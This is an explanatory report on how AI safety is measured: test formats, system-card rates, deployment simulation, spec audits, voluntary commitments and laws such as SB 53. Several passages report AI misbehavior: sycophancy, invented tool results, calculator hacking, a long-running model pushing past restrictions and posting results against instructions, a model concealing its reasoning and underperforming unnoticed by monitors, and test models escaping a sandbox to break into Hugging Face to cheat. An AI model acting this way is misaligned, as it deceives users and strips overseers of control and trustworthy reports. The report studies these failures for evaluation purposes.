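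Across 60,112 scored answers, models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because most of the tests were multiple choice and map-reduce usually failed to pass on the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller test with five models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

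This led to a second experiment, in which five models answered the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
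| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, far more than ReAct or the critic did. It also changed which model scored higher on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on the multiple-choice version, but Opus led by 75% to 60% on the open-ended version, so either company could have published a true figure showing its own model ahead.

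These differences reflect a change in the marking as well as in the question, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another language model judged the open-ended ones. They therefore do not mean that the models became safer when the options were removed, and Gringras says so explicitly. The distinction between the two changes matters less to someone reading a model card, because the developer chooses both the format and the marking, and the reader usually sees only the score.

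Averages also hid large differences between models. Under map-reduce, Opus's score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Testing only one of these models would have misled a developer about the other. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in the configuration people will use.

The study has weaknesses. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Opus was left out. The scaffolds were simple and written for the experiment, whereas commercial products add search, longer instructions and other tools. Gringras also discarded 2,000 answers on sycophancy that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

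## Safety rates in system cards, checked against rates after release

Anyone with access to a model can rerun an accuracy test, but to check how often the model misbehaves with real users, they need records of those users' conversations, which normally only the developer has. System cards contain many safety percentages that look like such rates, but most measure something else.

### Test scores and rates among users

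In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on a set of difficult prompts testing for harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content aimed at a person or group. About 18% of its answers therefore broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would break the policy on harassment, less than 1/300 of the rate on the difficult prompts.

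The error rate on the difficult set and the rate among users can both be correct. OpenAI built the set from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it states in the card that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. OpenAI can use the set to check whether a new model handles known weak points better. The rate among users also depends on how often people run into those weak points, which the set cannot measure.

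A test set of prompts that old models failed on can also make a new model look better than it is. Even if the new model fails as often overall, some of its failures will be on prompts the set leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar effect in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI expected its two older models to refuse fewer of them because other programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

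OpenAI also tests the model without the filters and other safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, so users should see fewer failures than the model alone would produce. The grading program that decides what counts as a failure can also be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, lower than the 0.943 of the model before it. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows, caused the lower score.

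### What a clean test result can rule out

Small test sets often miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1%. For *n* tests with no failures, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

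Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts without a failure, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes almost 300,000. A 1% rate would mean 100,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The true rate may well be much lower, but 300 tests without a failure cannot establish that, even if the developer drew them at random from those conversations.

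Many failures in ChatGPT are too rare for 300 random tests to detect reliably. OpenAI researchers later measured harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026. A model with that failure rate would pass all 300 random tests about 83% of the time.

These calculations assume that each test adds new information, but test writers often produce many variants of the same prompt. In Kaur's example, each template has 25 variants and a model's results on them are slightly correlated, so 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

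Test prompts also tend to differ from what people type. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. If a test leaves out the situations in which a model fails, we can't infer an upper limit on the failure rate among users, even from a million safe answers. Kaur adds that the comparison covers only ordinary use and that the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

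A hard test can also provide more evidence than a random one. Suppose a team of experts can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and developers almost never publish the real figures for their own testers, so readers usually cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model was safe or because the attack was weak.

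### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a model's safety rate among users before its release. The researchers work at OpenAI and had access to ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. OpenAI's researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, from which a program has removed identifying details. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Then they run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.

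Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply against written descriptions of the listed misbehavior. If it flags 37 replies in 100,000 for harassment, the forecast is 37 per 100,000. The researchers freeze the list, the grading instructions and the forecasts. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

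The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 covered unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other 9 mostly covered deceptive behavior, such as inventing web search results. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the forecasts are for the three later releases.

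GPT-5.4 is the most important test because Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 around its release in early March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on April 20. Although the new forecasts came about six weeks after release, the researchers could not have adjusted them to fit the outcomes if, according to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

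### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the hard prompts in system cards did. In the categories of unsafe content that have a hard-prompt test, simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a behavior would rise or fall between releases 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts, counting only changes of at least 1.5-fold. Across all 20 categories, simulation was right 84% of the time for changes that large.

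The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only 13 cases, of which simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts got seven. The two methods disagreed on five cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so their score did not change, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, while the hard prompts were right in 16, not much better than chance.

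Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
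|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method performed best on false statements about tools, in the first row. Their rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The method performed worst on calculator hacking, in the last row, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

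Overall, the simulation forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. They did better in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an improvement (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis had looked more favorable (p = 0.20) because someone had copied a GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found and reported the mistake themselves.

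They also compared the forecasts with rates estimated from the hard prompts. Simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the nine that changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, so readers cannot tell which forecasts to trust. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed at least 1.5-fold from the rate observed for GPT-5.2. Five of them got the direction of the change right, and three, including those for harassment and calculator hacking, got it wrong.

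Comparing two simulations is fairer than comparing a simulation with an observed rate, because a bias that affects both simulations partly cancels out. Williams and colleagues compared simulations when they scored direction, and OpenAI has since adopted this method in its system cards.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran the GPT-5.4 simulation, this time with real GPT-5.4 conversations. This removed any difference in what users asked, so the remaining error had to come from the simulation.

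Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that without simulation errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that their software produced replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Simulating tools is harder because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation.

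Tools matter most for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

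A third model then judged pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had this help, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the sessions apart. A more careful judge might still find differences. The sessions also came from OpenAI employees, whose work may differ from that of its customers.

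Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the typical category, rates varied more between weeks within one release than they changed from one release to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' hidden instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation. A rate in a system card could be out of date within weeks, even if it was accurate on the day of release.

### What a developer's own study leaves out

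The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts, API customers, OpenAI employees and OpenAI's coding product. People may be more likely to use a temporary chat or opt out when they want to discuss something sensitive, so the true rates across all of ChatGPT could be higher or lower than the measured ones.

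The same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it wrongly flags harmless jokes as harassment, it will do so in both, and the forecast will look accurate even though neither number is right. OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, but a close match is not further evidence that they are correct. Removing personal details can also cause errors. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suggests that this may have led the grader to flag some true statements as fabricated.

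OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, even though it could be the most serious one. OpenAI therefore still relies on hard prompts and expert attackers to test for severe risks.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a short track record. In hindsight, it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and the main evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behavior.

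### Forecasts printed in system cards

OpenAI has included simulated rates in its system cards since March 2026, so readers can in principle compare them with what happened after release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because ChatGPT has other safeguards. Williams and colleagues later measured a higher rate, 63.4 per 100,000. The system card's estimate was still fairly good, and it was closer than the 36.5 from their improved simulation.

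OpenAI did not check its next forecast, an April estimate that GPT-5.5 would produce 56 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the company had changed its simulation too much to compare that estimate fairly with the real rate. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future cards.

The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, was 8.6 per 100,000, which is 85% below the figure in the earlier card. Most of that difference must come from the change in method, because when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found significant changes only in sexual content, which rose by 40%, and in responses about mental health, where violations fell by roughly 40%. OpenAI warns that old and new scores on its hard prompts are generally not comparable, and the same caution applies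 to the harassment figures.

The new simulation seems more realistic. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's behavior on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold. That error measures how well the simulation imitates ChatGPT, but not how well OpenAI can predict what users will ask next.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they contain few signs of a test, which could change the model's behavior. Researchers call a model's ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness."

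Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

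A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures.

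The study doesn't show how much awareness of being tested changed the safety scores. Researchers at OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a score that is too favorable, while difficult prompts make the score less favorable. A reader cannot tell from the score which effect is larger. OpenAI takes many of its hard prompts from real conversations, so awareness probably distorts those scores less than results from invented scenarios.

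Newer models may make the problem harder to measure. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed, Astra could also deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors catching it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but if the monitor relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

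### A version that outsiders can run

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Researchers collected the roughly one million conversations in WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT.

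These forecasts, made from old conversations, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from conversations that old, but a user who chose between two models using them would still often choose the wrong one.

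*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method can therefore separate common failures from rare ones, but an individual forecast may be far off. For six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

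Outside testers also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But it is hard to tell from an answer alone that a model was less sure than it sounded, and forecasts of this concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

The main advantage of public conversations is that anyone can use them to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check them for any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

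The agreement is impressive because the tests are so different, but its meaning is unclear. Petri targets serious misbehavior such as deception and resistance to oversight, yet both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. The judge may also have favored OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They got nearly the same order when they used o3 as the judge instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has checked the forecasts for other companies' models against those companies' own logs, so WildChat provides a ranking of those models but no verified rates.

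### Behavior that the tests missed

A forecast that is accurate for 20 categories does not help predict behavior outside them. OpenAI has described several cases in which its tests missed behavior that later appeared in use.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch anyway. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required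 for a launch measured it.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and then used similar ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update, and it later admitted that its release notes had not included enough information. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

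Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study by Williams and colleagues, but OpenAI was not tracking it when it released the model. Once the company knew about the behavior, it could track it in later models, but the forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was still far too low.

The third case involves a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system built to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of employees used it under monitoring. The model sometimes kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models would have given up. Once, it posted results on a public website after its user had told it to share them only in an internal chat. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something that nobody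 would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for models with shorter tasks, had not captured this behavior.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Because the replay used known incidents, it could not show whether the model would misbehave in new ways. OpenAI restored limited access and in July 2026 reported seeing no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since.

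## Published rules for model behavior and companies' voluntary commitments

Several AI companies publish specifications that set out how their models should behave. When GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, it broke a rule that OpenAI had already published. Many companies have also made promises about their own conduct, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Outsiders can test a model against its specification, but a company's conduct is usually harder to check.

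### How SpecEval tests a model against its developer's rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, September 2025) was the first systematic audit of models against these documents. It used 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as the instruction in OpenAI's Model Spec to be "rationally optimistic".

For each statement, GPT-4.1 generated situations in which the statement might matter and turned them into prompts. In one, a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement. GPT-4.1 then answered the prompts and graded the results from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the grades, and gave them to the models under test. A judge model received the statement, with examples of following and breaking it, and marked each answer as compliant or not. GPT-4.1's answer to the student failed because it made unrealistic guarantees.

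In the main result, each company's model answered prompts about its own company's rules and then judged its own answers.

| Company | Rules | Statements | Prompts | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | Sparrow rules (2022) | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The companies have since replaced all three, so the scores are poor evidence of how current models behave.

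Google's low score may not mean that the company broke a promise. Ahmed and colleagues themselves chose to treat Sparrow's rules as Google's specification. Sparrow was a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, more than a year before the first Gemini model.

Like the scores on hard prompts in system cards, these are not failure rates among users, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. The selection may also have put GPT-4.1, but not Claude, at a disadvantage, because it included some prompts that GPT-4.1 had already handled badly.

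### Whether the rules distinguish one company's models from another's

A specification has predictive value if its developer's models follow it more often than other models do. Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison by testing 16 models from six companies on all three documents. Overall, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic had never promised to follow it. Every large developer probably trains for much of what a specification asks for, such as honesty or refusing to help with violence. If so, a buyer learns little from knowing which company wrote down a particular rule.

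The Model Spec's narrower rule that a refusal should usually be one sentence long and never preachy was more informative. OpenAI's models did well on it, and most other companies' models did poorly, including Claude, whose refusals were often long and sometimes sounded judgmental. A customer who wanted short refusals could have used the document to choose a model.

### When the judge or the rule is wrong

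Ahmed and colleagues had each company's model judge itself because they thought a model should, at a minimum, satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgment. A low score means the model either broke the rules or applied them inconsistently. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and still judge itself compliant.

When the researchers averaged the verdicts of all three companies' models, the scores changed little, so the models probably did not favor their own answers much. But all three judges could still make the same mistake. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, the model should try to prevent the harm, but it should also avoid advice that could injure someone if followed badly and offer only generic suggestions. Most models scored poorly on this rule. In one example, several models explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved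 a life. The judges failed them because the rule's wording, contrary to its purpose, ruled out such advice. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the scores on this rule were artificially low.

Conflicts between rules cause a related problem because the judges saw only one statement at a time. OpenAI ranks its rules. Nobody can override the hard safety limits, but users can change many defaults. If a user asks the model to roast them, for instance, the request generally takes priority over the rule against abuse. A judge shown only that rule might count a correct response as a violation.

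### Description or goal

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as partly a description of the company's models and partly a target, usually "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present". A model may depart from the spec because training has not caught up with a new rule or has accidentally taught it to break an old one. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that has learned to give the right answers for the wrong reasons may behave differently in a new one.

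This is candid, but it makes the Spec harder to use as a label. If a model breaks a rule, OpenAI can answer that the rule was still a goal, and the company does not list which rules its current models follow reliably. OpenAI also writes that when training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, it may change either the behavior or the Spec. A company can therefore raise its models' adherence scores by rewriting the rules, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model has improved. Sometimes a rule should be rewritten, as with the one that counted CPR instructions as a failure.

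The Spec also contains promises about OpenAI's own conduct, including that it will never use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally make its answers less objective. This promise already applies, so OpenAI could break it today. Users would struggle to find out because they normally can't see these instructions.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a test of how well models follow its Model Spec. The test uses a small number of example situations to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more than older ones. It believes most of the improvement is real and attributes a small part to testing older models against rules it wrote after training them. The trend is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the rules and the test and interpreted the results itself, and a few examples per statement are not enough to measure how often a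 model breaks a rule in use.

### OpenAI's October 2026 reorganization

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. The new version adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want, and drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

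This may be better guidance for a capable model, but it probably makes the Spec harder to test. People can easily agree on whether a refusal is one sentence long but may disagree about whether an answer shows care. OpenAI kept its firm safety limits, which outsiders can still test.

Examples could make the values more precise, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. He otherwise finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Earlier tests, including SpecEval, measured adherence to rules that OpenAI has since rewritten.

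### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done to meet these commitments.

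Many of the commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to employees who need it. For each indicator, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave one point if they found enough evidence.

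The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The average implies that the other five together earned eight of their 15 possible points, so they had published only about half of what the researchers looked for.

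A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company might protect its model weights very well without describing how, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also note that the commitment to protect weights is a poor fit for some signatories, which mostly do not develop models.

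The researchers deliberately excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so the scores come closer to measuring completeness than accuracy, and a point doesn't prove good conduct either.

The study also doesn't show whether signing changed what companies did. That would require comparing the signers with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own behavior before signing. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for dangerous abilities without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfillment, and that companies report after about six months on what they have done and whether the commitment changed it.

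### Laws that turn published frameworks into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These risks include AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control. The companies must follow their frameworks and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and companies may not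 punish employees who report catastrophic risks.

Each company still decides most of what its framework promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach because AI changes quickly and the companies have much of the expertise. It also calls for the law to generate evidence that governments can use to check companies' claims and write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

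The approach depends on someone checking that companies comply. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York City's law on hiring tools has also been weakly enforced. The Carnegie paper agrees that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems. SB 53's fines may also encourage companies to promise less.

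The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by this requirement. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

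The code specifies more of a framework's contents than SB 53 does, so frameworks written for it should be easier to compare. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers companies a free template based mainly on the code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. A template makes a company less likely to overlook a subject, but it may also make it easier for the company to comply in form without changing what it does.

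### Did OpenAI follow its own frameworks?

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify dangerous abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards at this level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

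OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work on its own for long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said its tests and experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but that it had no definitive test for the ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not think they were ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

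If OpenAI's reading of the framework is correct, it broke no promise. But outsiders who read the framework before the release could reasonably have expected safeguards that the model did not have, so the framework was a poor guide to what OpenAI would do.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

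OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework. Both documents cover cyberattacks, but according to the Midas Project, the older one does not assess loss of control.

The tiers are missing from the three system cards. OpenAI may still have assigned them internally, and it may have sent them to the EU's AI Office in reports that the public cannot see. A court would have to decide whether leaving them out of the cards violates SB 53.

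### The attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on a test. SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

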